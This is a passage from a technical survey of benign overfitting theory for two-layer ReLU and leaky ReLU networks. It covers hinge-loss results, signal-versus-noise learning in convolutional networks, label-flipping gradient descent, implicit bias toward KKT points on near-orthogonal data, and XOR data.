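George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, counted updates instead of using the ratio. Under the hinge loss, each active example adds either a vector of the same size or nothing to a neuron's weights, so the weights depend only on their starting values and on the number of updates from each example. The proof bounds the number of updates from correctly labelled examples and from flipped ones, which shows that training stops after at most about n/α steps,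 whereas under the logistic loss the weights grow forever. The starting weight vectors must again be no longer than a constant times the step size.

Their inputs have length one, with the signal and the noise exactly perpendicular. If γ denotes the signal's share of the squared length (again unrelated to the slope of the leaky ReLU), then ‖μ‖² is about γd in the scaling used so far. Let k be the number of flipped examples, at most a small fraction of n. Up to constants, and assuming enough neurons (m ≥ C log(n/δ) for the first two cases), they proved three results:

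- If ‖μ‖² is between √(d log(n/δ)) and d/n, the network fits every label and its clean test error is at most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d). Such a signal exists only if d ≥ C·n² log(n/δ).
- If ‖μ‖² is below √(d/n) and d ≥ C·n² log(n/δ), the network fits every label and its clean test error is at least 1/8.
- If ‖μ‖² is between d/n and d/k, the network fits the correct labels only, and its clean test error is again at most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d). Here the condition is d ≥ C log(n/δ)/γ², which falls from order n² log n at the weak end of the range to order k² log n at the strong end.

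The case of no overfitting depends on the ReLU being flat for negative inputs. Correctly labelled examples turn each neuron towards one class. An example with a flipped label lies in the class opposite to its label, so the neurons that could help to fit it stop responding to it. Its own updates then reduce the response of the remaining neurons until they also output zero on it. At that point the network's output on the example is exactly zero, its loss is exactly one, and it can cause no further updates. A leaky ReLU would still pass on a gradient, so the example would continue to update the network.

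When the signal is weaker, each flipped example needs at least one neuron that responds to it throughout training. George and colleagues call this neuron a carrier. Updates from correct examples could switch a carrier off, but these examples reach nearly zero loss early. After that they contribute only occasional updates, spread over most of the neurons, so no carrier receives enough of them to stop responding to its flipped example.

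The harmful case can occur even without flipped labels, because the noise parts dominate every update and the network memorises correct labels in the same way as wrong ones. The proof uses the identity φ(q) − φ(−q) = q for ReLU, which makes f(x) − f(−x) a linear function of x. If that function has the wrong sign, the network misclassifies either x or −x. This happens with constant probability when the weights hold much more noise than signal.

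George and colleagues stress that the rule "take the sign of μ·x" is perfect in their model for any positive signal, so the failure comes from training rather than from overlap between the classes. But a perfect rule can be impossible to find from n examples. Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound for Gaussian noise implies that every method performs poorly when ‖μ‖² is below roughly √(d/n), the same threshold. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the failure there.

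The next table compares the hinge-loss results with those for ReLU and the logistic loss. It uses n = 1,000, k = 10, m = 1,000 and d = 100 million, with all constants set to one, so the boundaries are only rough.

| Signal strength ‖μ‖² | Hinge loss, George and colleagues | Logistic loss, Xu and Gu |
|---|---|---|
| below 320 | fits all labels, clean test error at least 1/8 | no guarantee |
| 320 to 1,400 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
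| 1,400 to 26,000 | no guarantee | benign |
| 26,000 to 100,000 | benign | benign |
| 100,000 to 10 million | fits correct labels only, predicts well | no guarantee |

The wide gap in the hinge-loss column probably comes from the proof technique. George and colleagues bound a new point's inner product with each training noise vector separately, which introduces a factor of n that Xu and Gu avoid by treating the accumulated noise as a whole. George and colleagues also conjecture that their upper limit of d/k can be relaxed.

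All three groups wanted to weaken the dimension condition. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett noted that benign overfitting in linear regression needs d to be much larger than n, and that local interpolation rules are known to predict suboptimally on one-dimensional inputs. They asked when a network with md > n can overfit benignly even though n is larger than d. Xu and Gu hoped for a condition of the form md ≫ n, which depends on the number of parameters rather than on the input dimension alone. In 2024, Karhadkar and colleagues lowered the required d from order n² to proportional to n, for leaky ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss.

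## 2022 to 2025: when the network learns the signal and when it learns the noise

In the standard data model, every input is a sum of signal and noise, so every training step mixes the two. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead put them in separate parts of the input. This let them track how much of each a network learns during training, and prove conditions under which it predicts well and others under which it doesn't. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, working at the same time, proved only conditions under which a network predicts well.

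### Separate patches for signal and noise

Each input in this model consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch is yμ, the signal multiplied by the label y = ±1. The other is a Gaussian noise vector z, with standard deviation σ_p in every direction perpendicular to μ and no component along μ. The order of the patches is random, and all labels are correct. Cao and colleagues modelled the inputs on images, where some regions show the object and others only background.

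The network has m neurons, called filters, for class +1 and another m for class −1. Each filter w processes both patches, and the output is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ₊ [φ(w·x₁) + φ(w·x₂)] − (1/m) Σ₋ [φ(w·x₁) + φ(w·x₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are the patches and the two sums run over the filters of class +1 and class −1. The activation is a ReLU raised to a power, φ(u) = max(0, u)^q with q > 2. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the filters.

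Every update is a combination of μ and the training noise vectors z_i. At any point in training, a filter of class +1 therefore has the form

w = w⁽⁰⁾ + s·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i z_i/‖z_i‖².

w⁽⁰⁾ is the random starting value of w. The coefficient s is the change in w·μ since the start of training, and ρ_i is approximately the change in w·z_i. For class −1, the signal term has the opposite sign. A network with large s classifies new inputs correctly. When d is larger than n, a network can also fit all the training labels with large ρ_i and almost no s, but this doesn't help it classify a new input, which has a new noise patch.

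This problem is in one respect far easier than the standard one, because the signal patch contains no noise. The same vector appears in every example, up to its sign, so comparing the patches of a few examples would reveal it. Since the data contain enough information, any failure of gradient descent here is due to the training method. In the standard model, however, Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound rules out good prediction by any method when the signal is weak enough.

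### Which part grows first

Write g_i, as before, for the factor that is near 1 for a badly misclassified example and near 0 for a well-fitted one. One step of size α increases the coefficients of a class +1 filter by

(α/(nm)) Σ_i g_i φ′(w·y_iμ) ‖μ‖² for s, and

(α/(nm)) g_i φ′(w·z_i) ‖z_i‖² for ρ_i, if example i has label +1.

Many examples contribute to s, but only example i contributes to ρ_i. However, z_i is usually much longer than μ. Cao and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), which is about the length of μ divided by the length of z_i.

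Growth has to start from the random initial weights. The slope φ′(u) = q·u^(q−1) is zero at u = 0, so a filter exactly perpendicular to μ would never move towards it. With initialisation scale ω, the starting value of w·μ is of size ω‖μ‖ and that of w·z_i is of size ωσ_p√d. Early in training, all the g_i are close to 1/2, and a projection u on the signal grows by an amount proportional to (α/m)‖μ‖²u^(q−1) per step. This growth accelerates as u increases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of steps needed to reach a projection of order one is

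- m/(α ω^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q) for the signal,
- nm/(α ω^(q−2) (σ_p√d)^q) for a noise vector.

The second number divided by the first is n·SNR^q, so the signal grows first when n·SNR^q is above one. The initialisation scale cancels.

When n = 1,000, q = 3 and SNR = 0.2, a noise vector z_i is 5 times as long as μ. Its starting projection is 5 times as large, and the factor ‖z_i‖² in its update is 25 times as large as ‖μ‖². But about a thousand examples contribute to the signal and only one to each noise vector, so the signal grows 1,000/(5 × 25) = 8 times as fast. At SNR = 0.05, the ratio is 1,000/(20 × 400) = 1/8, so the noise grows 8 times as fast.

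Once either part reaches order one, the training margins are large and the g_i shrink, so the other part stays close to its starting size. Cao and colleagues prove this above and below the threshold, except in a gap of logarithmic factors. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the training loss falls to any chosen ε, the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²), and no noise coefficient exceeds ωσ_p√d. If n·SNR^q is small enough, the training loss still falls to ε, but s stays of order ω‖μ‖ and the test loss stays above a constant.

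The second result concerns the loss. A constant loss doesn't by itself imply many errors, because a network whose outputs on new inputs are tiny but have the right sign has a loss of about log 2. In this setting, however, a typical filter responds more than n times as strongly to a new noise patch as to the signal patch, so the sign of the output is probably close to random unless the network is very wide.

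The benign case also involves almost no memorisation. Because all the labels are correct, the network can fit them using the signal, and it overfits only in the sense that its training loss goes to zero. Cao and colleagues expected their main message to hold with flipped labels, but a network can fit a flipped label only through that example's noise patch, which their proof doesn't cover.

### The limits on the starting weights

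The calculation above ignores interference between the examples. When the noise coefficients are of order one, the other examples shift w·z_i by at most order n/√d, summing absolute values as before. If this shift is negative and larger in magnitude than the starting projection, φ is zero on z_i and ρ_i stops growing.

The power q makes this a real concern, because the examples don't grow in step. The time to reach order one depends on the starting projection, so some examples have coefficients of order one while others are still close to their starting values. To keep the slower examples growing, Cao and colleagues require the starting projection on a noise vector to exceed the largest possible interference:

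ωσ_p√d ≥ n/√d, up to logarithms.

The starting weights also need an upper limit, partly because training continues for a long time after the signal reaches order one, and the noise coefficients must stay small throughout. In that time the noise coefficients grow by at most about m²·SNR⁻²·(ωσ_p√d)^(q−1), and this growth must be less than ωσ_p√d. When the signal grows first, SNR⁻² is at most about n^(2/q), so for q = 3 the requirement is ωσ_p√d ≤ 1/(m²n^(2/3)).

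The second reason is the test loss. The projection of a filter on a new noise patch has standard deviation of about ωσ_p√d, so the chance that it exceeds 1/2 is about exp(−c/(ωσ_p√d)²) for some constant c. Bringing this down to exp(−n²) takes ωσ_p√d ≤ 1/n. The condition in the theorem covers both requirements. For q = 3, in the case where noise vectors are longer than μ, the initialisation must satisfy

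n/√d ≤ ωσ_p√d ≤ 1/(m²n).

Such an ω exists only if √d ≥ m²n², which means d ≥ m⁴n⁴. For 100 examples and 100 filters per class, that is 10¹⁶ dimensions. The requirement changes with q. It is d ≥ m²n⁴ for q ≥ 4 and d ≥ m⁸n⁶ for q = 2.5, and the exponents grow without limit as q approaches 2.

The lower limit on ω matters only for proving that the network memorises noise when the signal is weak. When the signal grows first, the noise coefficients and the interference between them stay tiny, and the steps in this half of the proof need d to be only of order n², up to logarithms. The m⁴n⁴ condition is therefore needed to prove both good and bad outcomes under one set of assumptions, but good prediction doesn't depend on it. Part of the exponent on n also comes from choosing exp(−n²) as the target test loss.

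### Plain ReLU and flipped labels

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a similar pair of results for the ordinary ReLU, with each label flipped with probability η. They also allowed the noise patch to have a component along μ. Their condition on the dimension is

d ≥ C·max(n‖μ‖² log T/σ_p², n² log(nm/δ)(log T)²),

where T is the largest number of training steps that the theorem covers. Apart from the noise scale σ_p and the extra logarithms, this is the condition of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, and the limits on η and ‖μ‖ match theirs too. The width enters only through a logarithm.

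The initialisation scale now has an upper limit but no lower one. An active ReLU neuron has slope one however small its projection is, so the projection doesn't need to start large. As in Xu and Gu's proof for fully connected networks, a filter of the right class that is active on a training noise patch at the start stays active, however small the starting weights are, because the example's own term outweighs the interference when d is well above n².

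Because every active filter grows at the same speed, s stays within constant factors of SNR² times the sum of the filter's positive noise coefficients throughout training. The network therefore always learns both the signal and the noise, and whether it predicts well depends on how the two compare on a new input.

Suppose that a filter has memorised about n noise vectors with coefficients of size ρ. Its signal coefficient is then about n·SNR²·ρ. As with the averaging classifier, the combined effect of the memorised vectors on a new noise patch grows only like √n, and its standard deviation is about ρ√(n/d). The square of the signal divided by this standard deviation is

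n·d·SNR⁴ = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d).

Kou and colleagues prove that when this quantity is above a constant, the error against noisy test labels is at most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)) for a constant C₂. They also prove that the error is at least η + 0.1 when the quantity is below a smaller constant.

As in the fully connected networks of the previous section, a bound on the ratio of the examples' losses keeps the examples with flipped labels from reversing the growth of s. The condition on d makes n·SNR² small, so the margin of each training example is close to the average of its own noise coefficients over the filters. The network therefore fits even the correctly labelled examples mainly by memorising their noise, and the signal matters only on new inputs. In Cao and colleagues' benign case, by contrast, the network fits the training set through the signal alone.

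The proof of the lower bound uses the noise patch's contribution to the output, G(z). The true label of a new input is independent of z, so the network is wrong half the time whenever |G(z)| is larger than the signal's contribution. Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector v, of length at most 0.06σ_p, such that for every z, |G| exceeds the signal's contribution for at least one of z, −z, z + v and −z + v. The probabilities of these four events must therefore add up to at least one. Shifting a Gaussian vector by v changes any probability by at most 0.03, so |G(z)| exceeds the signal's contribution with probability at least 0.22. The clean test error is therefore at least 0.11, a bound well below the 0.5 error of random guessing.

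Their simulations used 20 training examples, 10 filters per class, a noise rate of 0.1 and σ_p = 1, with d between 100 and 1,100 and ‖μ‖ between 1 and 11. After 100 steps the training loss was below 0.01 in every setting, so the networks had fitted all the labels. With d = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 5, the test error fell to 0.1, the lowest possible at this noise rate. Benign overfitting therefore occurred with d only five times n, far below what the theorem assumes, since n² is 400 and n‖μ‖² is 500.

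The simulations are a weak test of memorisation because a training set of 20 contains only about two flipped labels. They also test the predicted threshold over a limited range, because raising d from 100 to 1,100 should raise the required ‖μ‖ by a factor of only about 1.8. In the run with d = 100, the largest and smallest training margins never differed by more than 6. This is consistent with the constant gap in the theorem, but a gap of 6 still allows one example to have about 400 times the influence of another.

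### Noise that differs between classes

Both of these models assume that the noise has the same distribution in every class, so memorising a noise patch does not help the network classify new inputs. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) drops this assumption because theorems based on it predict harmful overfitting whenever the noise is strong compared with the signal, yet large networks rarely show it. Experiments have also found that memorising unusual examples can improve test accuracy.

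The revised model has K classes, each with its own signal vector. The noise patch for class k is A_kζ, where the coordinates of ζ are independent and symmetric around zero, and the matrix A_k determines the directions in which the noise varies. No labels are flipped.

Suppose the noise of one class varies mainly in one set of directions and that of another class in a different set. The filters of the first class then accumulate noise vectors in those first directions. A new input of that class has a noise patch in the same directions, so those filters respond strongly to it. A linear classifier couldn't use this, because the noise is as likely to be z as −z and the responses would average to zero. ReLU filters ignore negative projections, so their total response measures how large the projections are, which differs between classes.

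Write n_k for the number of training examples in class k and ‖M‖_F for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The theorem's measure of this effect, comparing class k with class j, is the noise correlation ratio

Γ_kj = n_k‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F² / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F²).

A large signal-to-noise ratio still gives low test error on all inputs of a class. A large Γ gives low error, with an exponent proportional to L²Γ, on what the paper calls long-tailed data, meaning inputs whose noise patch gets a response from their own class's filters at least L times the typical size of that response. This definition depends on the trained network and already assumes a strong response from the right class. The theorem adds that the other classes' filters respond less. Overfitting is provably harmful only when both ratios are small. Since n_j is in the denominator, more data for one class can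 also raise the error bound for unusual members of another.

The condition on the dimension becomes a condition on how the noise spreads:

Tr(A_iᵀA_i) ≥ C·n‖A_iᵀA_j‖_F log(n²/δ) for all classes i and j.

For isotropic noise, the trace is d and the norm is √d, so d must again be of order n², up to logarithmic factors. In general, when i = j, the squared ratio of the trace to the norm is the effective rank R_0 from Bartlett and colleagues' theory of linear regression. The noise therefore needs an effective rank of order n², and adding coordinates in which it barely varies doesn't help. In linear regression, the corresponding rank of the low-variance directions only has to be well above n. The theorem also requires a width of at least a constant times n, whereas Kou and colleagues' result requires a width of only log n.

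The synthetic experiments had five classes, 100 examples per class, 1,000 dimensions and 100 neurons per class. Test accuracy was close to perfect at high Γ, even when the signal had almost no strength. But the experiments raised Γ by increasing the noise variance in a single direction for each class. At the highest values of Γ, nearly all the noise variance was in that direction, and the effective rank was only a few, compared with n² = 250,000. The experiments show that class-specific noise can help prediction, but not in the regime that the theorem covers.

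The evidence from real images is less direct. It relies on a score for how much each image adds to ‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F², estimated from the covariance of its class. High-scoring images tended to be scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 much more than removing low-scoring images did. This fits the theory, but unusual images could also be useful for reasons unrelated to noise covariance.

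### Flipping labels during training

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, kept Cao and colleagues' data but changed the training method. At every step, their algorithm randomly flips each training label with a small probability p and computes the gradient with the resulting labels. The original labels are all correct and the flips are redrawn at each step, so no example's label is consistently wrong during training.

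With the squared ReLU activation (q = 2) and SNR below about 1/√n, ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss down to any chosen ε, but the test error is at least 0.24. This matches Cao and colleagues' threshold for q = 2. The next table compares the thresholds for the three activations, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the squared ReLU, Huang and colleagues proved only that overfitting is harmful below the threshold.

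| Activation | Gradient descent learns mostly noise when | SNR at the threshold for n = 100, d = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | n·d·SNR⁴ < 1 | 0.00003 |
| Squared ReLU | n·SNR² < 1 | 0.1 |
| Cubed ReLU | n·SNR³ < 1 | 0.22 |

For ReLU, a higher dimension makes a given SNR easier to handle, because the signal keeps growing alongside the memorised noise, and new noise patches are closer to perpendicular to the memorised noise. For higher powers of ReLU, the signal barely grows once the noise is ahead, so raising d at fixed SNR doesn't help.

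With label flipping, Huang and colleagues prove that the test error falls to at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) at the same low SNR, although the training loss stays above a constant. The memorised noise coefficients stop growing at a constant size, and the signal coefficient eventually reaches a constant size too. Interference from the n memorised vectors on a new input is at most of order n/√d, which gives the d/n² in the exponent. Reaching this test error takes about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent needs to fit the training set, for a suitable choice of ε.

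The noise stops growing because flipped labels push back harder as the network fits an example more confidently. An unflipped label pushes the example's margin M up with strength 1/(1 + e^M), while a flipped one pushes it down with strength 1/(1 + e^(−M)). With flip probability p, the two balance on average at M = log((1 − p)/p), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.1.

That balance alone doesn't explain why the signal keeps growing, because the same random push from each example acts on both the signal and the noise. With infinitely small steps, the signal would stop growing when the noise did. With finite steps, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves a noise projection 1% lower, so the noise can hold steady only if the average push is slightly positive. The signal accumulates that small push from all the examples and keeps growing.

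This effect is proportional to the step size. The theorem requires steps no larger than about 1/(σ_p²d), where the effect looks too weak to produce the rate of signal growth that Huang and colleagues derive. Their main simulation uses n = 200, d = 2,000, σ_p = 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, which is about 250 times that limit. A single step there can change a noise projection by around a tenth.

In that simulation, ordinary gradient descent reached a training loss near zero but had poor test accuracy. With label flipping at p = 0.1, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 while the test accuracy rose steadily. The SNR was about 0.09, so n·SNR² was 1.6, close to the threshold. In further runs, with n from 100 to 700 and SNR from 0.03 to 0.10, label flipping gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings than ordinary gradient descent did.

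The stated condition on the dimension is d of order max(n², n‖μ‖²/σ_p²), up to logarithms, but the limits on the starting weights imply a stricter one. They require

nd^(−3/4)/σ_p ≤ ω ≤ min(d^(−5/8)/‖μ‖, d^(−1/2)/σ_p).

Such an ω exists only if d is at least n⁴ and at least (n‖μ‖/σ_p)⁸. With ‖μ‖ = σ_p and 200 examples, the second condition requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ dimensions. As in Cao and colleagues' theorem, the requirement on d comes largely from the starting weights. The simulations suggest that label flipping works in far fewer dimensions.

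Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the images' high-frequency components. Label flipping gave higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise increased.

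## 2023: what near-orthogonal data makes a trained network compute

The proofs in the last two sections follow a network's weights step by step. Another approach is to analyse only the limit of training indefinitely. With the logistic loss, this limit has a simple description, and nearly perpendicular training inputs almost determine which class a leaky ReLU network predicts in the limit.

### Where training ends

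Many weights fit the same training labels. The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though no penalty in the loss favours them. For example, Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights w of a linear classifier towards the max-margin classifier, although the loss contains no term for the length of w.

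The version for networks relies on homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the first-layer weights of a ReLU or leaky ReLU network by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Scaling up the weights therefore never changes the predicted class, which depends only on their direction. Dividing the smallest training margin by the length of the weights gives the normalised margin, which allows a fair comparison between directions.

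Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose the average loss at some point falls below (log 2)/n, so that the network fits every label. From then on, they proved, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. Any direction that the weights approach is a KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, of the max-margin problem

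minimise ½‖W‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the weights settle on one direction, because the path traced by W/‖W‖ has finite length. Smoothness and homogeneity alone don't guarantee this, since Lyu and Li had constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. The theory requires homogeneity, which is broken by skip connections and by bias terms (added constants) in deeper networks. Bias terms in the hidden neurons of a two-layer network preserve it, and later work applies the theory to such networks on low-dimensional data with a constant true label.

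At a KKT point, every training margin is at least one, and pushes from the training examples exactly balance the pull towards shorter weights. Only examples with a margin of exactly one can push. For a two-layer network the balance is

w_j = a_j Σ_i λ_i y_i φ′(w_j·x_i) x_i,

where λ_i ≥ 0 is the strength of example i's push, and λ_i = 0 if its margin exceeds one. The right-hand side looks like a single gradient step from zero, with λ_i in place of αg_i/n. The resemblance has a simple cause. Weights that grow forever in a fixed direction eventually consist almost entirely of their own updates, and an example whose margin stays proportionally larger than the others' has an exponentially smaller g_i, so its share vanishes.

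For a linear classifier, the only KKT point is the max-margin solution, but a network may have KKT points far from the smallest-norm weights that fit the data. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives a construction in which gradient flow ends at a suboptimal KKT point with constant probability over the random initialisation. In general, therefore, we can infer little about how a network predicts from the fact that training ends at a KKT point, but near-orthogonal data are an exception.

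### Why the weights come out nearly uniform

*Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) proved the main structural result, and in 2023 Frei and colleagues sharpened it and applied it to noisy labels. The inputs must meet the summed near-orthogonality condition described earlier, with a constant p of at least 3 for linear classifiers and at least 3/γ³ for leaky ReLU networks, but the labels can be arbitrary.

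The argument is short for a linear classifier. Suppose all inputs have squared length d, let ζ be the largest absolute inner product between two of them, and write w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i. The condition is then d ≥ pnζ. Take the example with the largest weight, λ_max. Its own term contributes λ_max·d to its margin, and the other examples can subtract at most nζλ_max, which is at most λ_max·d/p. Its margin is therefore at least λ_max·d(1 − 1/p). But an example with a positive weight has a margin of exactly one, so

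λ_max ≤ 1/(d(1 − 1/p)).

In the other direction, every example needs a margin of at least one, and the other examples can supply at most nζλ_max, or 1/(p − 1). The example's own term has to supply the rest, so

λ_i ≥ (1/d)(1 − 1/(p − 1)).

Dividing the two bounds shows that no weight exceeds another by more than a factor of p/(p − 2), which is 3 at p = 3, 1.25 at p = 10 and 1.02 at p = 100. This calculation serves the same purpose as the loss-ratio bound without tracking the training steps. It still needs d of order n² log n on the standard data because it sums the absolute values of the inner products.

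The same reasoning works for a leaky ReLU network, with some factors of γ lost because the slopes vary. For inputs of equal length, the largest λ_i is at most

(1/γ²)(1 + 2/(γp − 2))

times the smallest, or 4.8 times when γ = 1/2 and p has its minimum value of 24. Each example's own term then outweighs the interference inside every neuron as well. A neuron with positive output weight has w_j·x_i > 0 for every training example labelled +1 and w_j·x_i < 0 for every one labelled −1. Its slope is therefore 1 on the first group and γ on the second, and the KKT equation gives the same weight vector for all such neurons:

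v = (1/√m)(Σ λ_i x_i over label +1 − γ Σ λ_i x_i over label −1).

The neurons with negative output weight all share a vector u, which has the same formula with the two labels exchanged. A network of any width thus ends with only two distinct neurons. If half of the neurons have each sign, its output is

f(x) = (√m/2)(φ(v·x) − φ(u·x)).

Because φ is increasing, f(x) is positive exactly when v·x > u·x, so the predicted class is the sign of (v − u)·x. The vector v − u is a positive multiple of Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i. The network's output is still nonlinear in x, but its decision boundary is that of a linear classifier with weight vector Σ_i s_i y_i x_i, where the coefficients s_i are all of the same order.

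The factor 1/γ² in the bound appears to be an artefact. Given the slopes, example i's own term contributes λ_i·d(1 + γ²)/2 to its margin. If the inputs have equal length and p is large, this contribution must be close to one for every example, so the λ_i are nearly equal for any γ. The network's boundary then approaches that of the averaging classifier, whose weight vector is the sum of y_i x_i.

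### Any width, any start, but a distant limit

Frei and colleagues also proved in 2022 that gradient flow from any starting weights eventually brings the loss below (log 2)/n under the same condition on the inputs. The description of the end point therefore holds for every width and every initialisation, whereas the theorems in the previous sections needed tiny starting weights. A network that starts in the lazy regime arrives at the same two neurons as one that starts with tiny weights.

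That generality holds only in the limit of infinite training time. For example, with n = 1,000, m = 1,000 and γ = 1/2, the near-orthogonality condition requires d to be about 16 billion. Starting weights of scale 1/√d then have a total length of about 32, while the KKT solution with margins of one has a length of only about 0.0003. The learned part of the weights therefore becomes as large as the random part once the margins reach about 100,000, when the loss is around e^(−100,000). The theorem gives no guarantee about the network's predictions before then.

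Ordinary training can be far from its limit in practice too. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a fixed step size, and after 10,000 passes through the data the normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. With step sizes that grew as the loss shrank, it reached about 0.0012.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Frei and colleagues (2022) used the stable rank of the weight matrix to measure how closely a network approached a simple solution. The stable rank is the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. It is 1 when all neurons point along a single line and large when they point in many directions. With a standard initialisation, the stable rank of a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons never fell below 74 in a million training steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it dropped quickly to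 3.25. Training and test accuracies were almost the same in the two runs despite the difference in rank.

Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, studied gradient descent instead of gradient flow. They proved that, on near-orthogonal data, the weight matrix of the leaky ReLU neurons of each sign approaches a stable rank of 1, at a rate of only 1/log t after t steps. All the training margins become equal relative to the norm of the weights. To show that the limit is a KKT point, they had to assume that the weights converge in direction.

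For ordinary ReLU, Kou and colleagues proved a weaker result: the stable rank stays below a constant. In an example with exactly perpendicular inputs, it tends to about 2 for the neurons of each sign. There, the random initialisation alone determines which neurons respond to which examples, and the neurons never merge into one. Frei and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that the boundary might no longer be linear if ReLU replaced leaky ReLU.

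### Two kinds of data with noisy labels

When the network has the same decision boundary as a nearly uniform sum, benign overfitting follows much as it does for the averaging classifier, and the signal must fall in much the same range. Frei and colleagues worked this out in 2023 for two families of data, with each label flipped independently with probability η.

In one family of distributions, the sign of a single coordinate of x determines the true label. That coordinate has a large variance λ, while the others have variance 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the near-orthogonality condition requires d to be at least about nλ and n², and the excess error is at most of order √d/λ. For n = 1,000 and d = 100 million, the largest allowed λ is about 100,000, which makes the bound about 0.1.

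The bound shrinks like a power of d, not exponentially, because the informative coordinate can be arbitrarily close to zero, where a little interference is enough to misclassify a point. The bound also looks loose. Summing the n noise vectors, treated as nearly perpendicular, gives an error of order √(d/n)/λ, which agrees with the threshold that Muthukumar and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

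The other family has k clusters with nearly perpendicular means μ_1, …, μ_k, and all points in a cluster share a true label. The dimension condition is the familiar d ≥ C·max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the longest mean. If all the means have length ‖μ‖, the clean test error is at most

exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C′k²d)).

The k² appears because only about n/k examples carry any one cluster's signal, while the noise of all n examples interferes. With ten clusters, the exponent is a hundred times smaller than with one pair of opposite clusters. Frei and colleagues note that the proof, slightly modified, also covers the standard data model.

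These results tolerate far more label noise than the step-by-step proof for smoothed leaky ReLU. The KKT argument allows η up to 0.49γ², or about 12% at γ = 1/2, and up to 49% for linear classifiers. The cluster model shows why. Let τ be the ratio of the largest example weight to the smallest. Even if the flipped examples had the largest weights and the correct ones the smallest, the correct ones would still outweigh them when 1 − η > τη. The true ratio is probably close to 1 for any γ, so the 12% limit is probably too low. However, the KKT argument requires the flips to be random rather than adversarial, and its guarantee applies to the limit of training, not to any particular step.

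### The objection that this is only a linear classifier

Frei and colleagues' theorem makes the network predictable by showing that its decision boundary is linear. Benign overfitting in such a network is then arguably just benign overfitting in a linear classifier, which Chatterji and Long had already proved, with the hidden layer contributing nothing. In 2022, Frei and colleagues pointed out that the same theorem guarantees that the network fails on data that no linear rule can classify.

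The standard example is XOR data, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". It has four clusters with Gaussian noise around the means +μ₁, −μ₁, +μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and of equal length ‖μ‖. Points around ±μ₁ have true label +1 and points around ±μ₂ have true label −1. The points x and −x are equally likely and have the same true label, but w·x has opposite signs at the two points, so every linear rule sign(w·x) is wrong exactly half the time. A leaky ReLU network trained to its limit on near-orthogonal XOR data fits all the training labels but classifies new points at chance, whatever its width and starting weights.

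Xu and colleagues showed in 2023 that an ordinary ReLU network can do better. A fraction of the labels, at most a small constant, is flipped, and gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the first layer. The starting weights are again tiny compared with the first update. For a large constant C, they assume

‖μ‖² ≥ C·n^0.51·√d and d ≥ C·n²‖μ‖².

With high probability, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, at every step from 1 to √n. Its clean test error is close to one half after step 1, but from step C·n^0.01 to step √n it is at most exp(−c·n^2.01) for some constant c, which is practically zero. This was the first proof of benign overfitting in a neural network classifier on data that no linear rule can separate.

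Such a delay between fitting the training data and predicting well is called grokking. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The delay in Xu and colleagues' theorem is short. For n = 1,000, n^0.01 is 1.07 and √n is 32, so the network in the theorem goes from chance to near-perfect prediction within a few dozen steps.

### How the neurons align

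After one step, the network is nearly linear. Each weight vector is approximately a multiple of the sum of y_i x_i over the examples that activated the neuron at the start, and each example activates about half of the neurons at random. Adding up the neurons and using φ(q) − φ(−q) = q gives, for a wide network,

f(x) ≈ (α/(8n)) Σ_i y_i x_i·x.

This is the averaging classifier, which fits every training label when the dimension is this high. It is useless on new points here because the clusters at +μ₁ and −μ₁ shift the average in opposite directions.

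Individual neurons, however, are not balanced. For example, with n = 1,000 examples, 250 from each cluster, and no flipped labels for simplicity, a neuron with positive output weight might start out responding to 130 of the inputs around +μ₁, 120 around −μ₁, 128 around +μ₂ and 122 around −μ₂. In the table, each active example's push counts as one unit, and interference between the noise vectors is left out.

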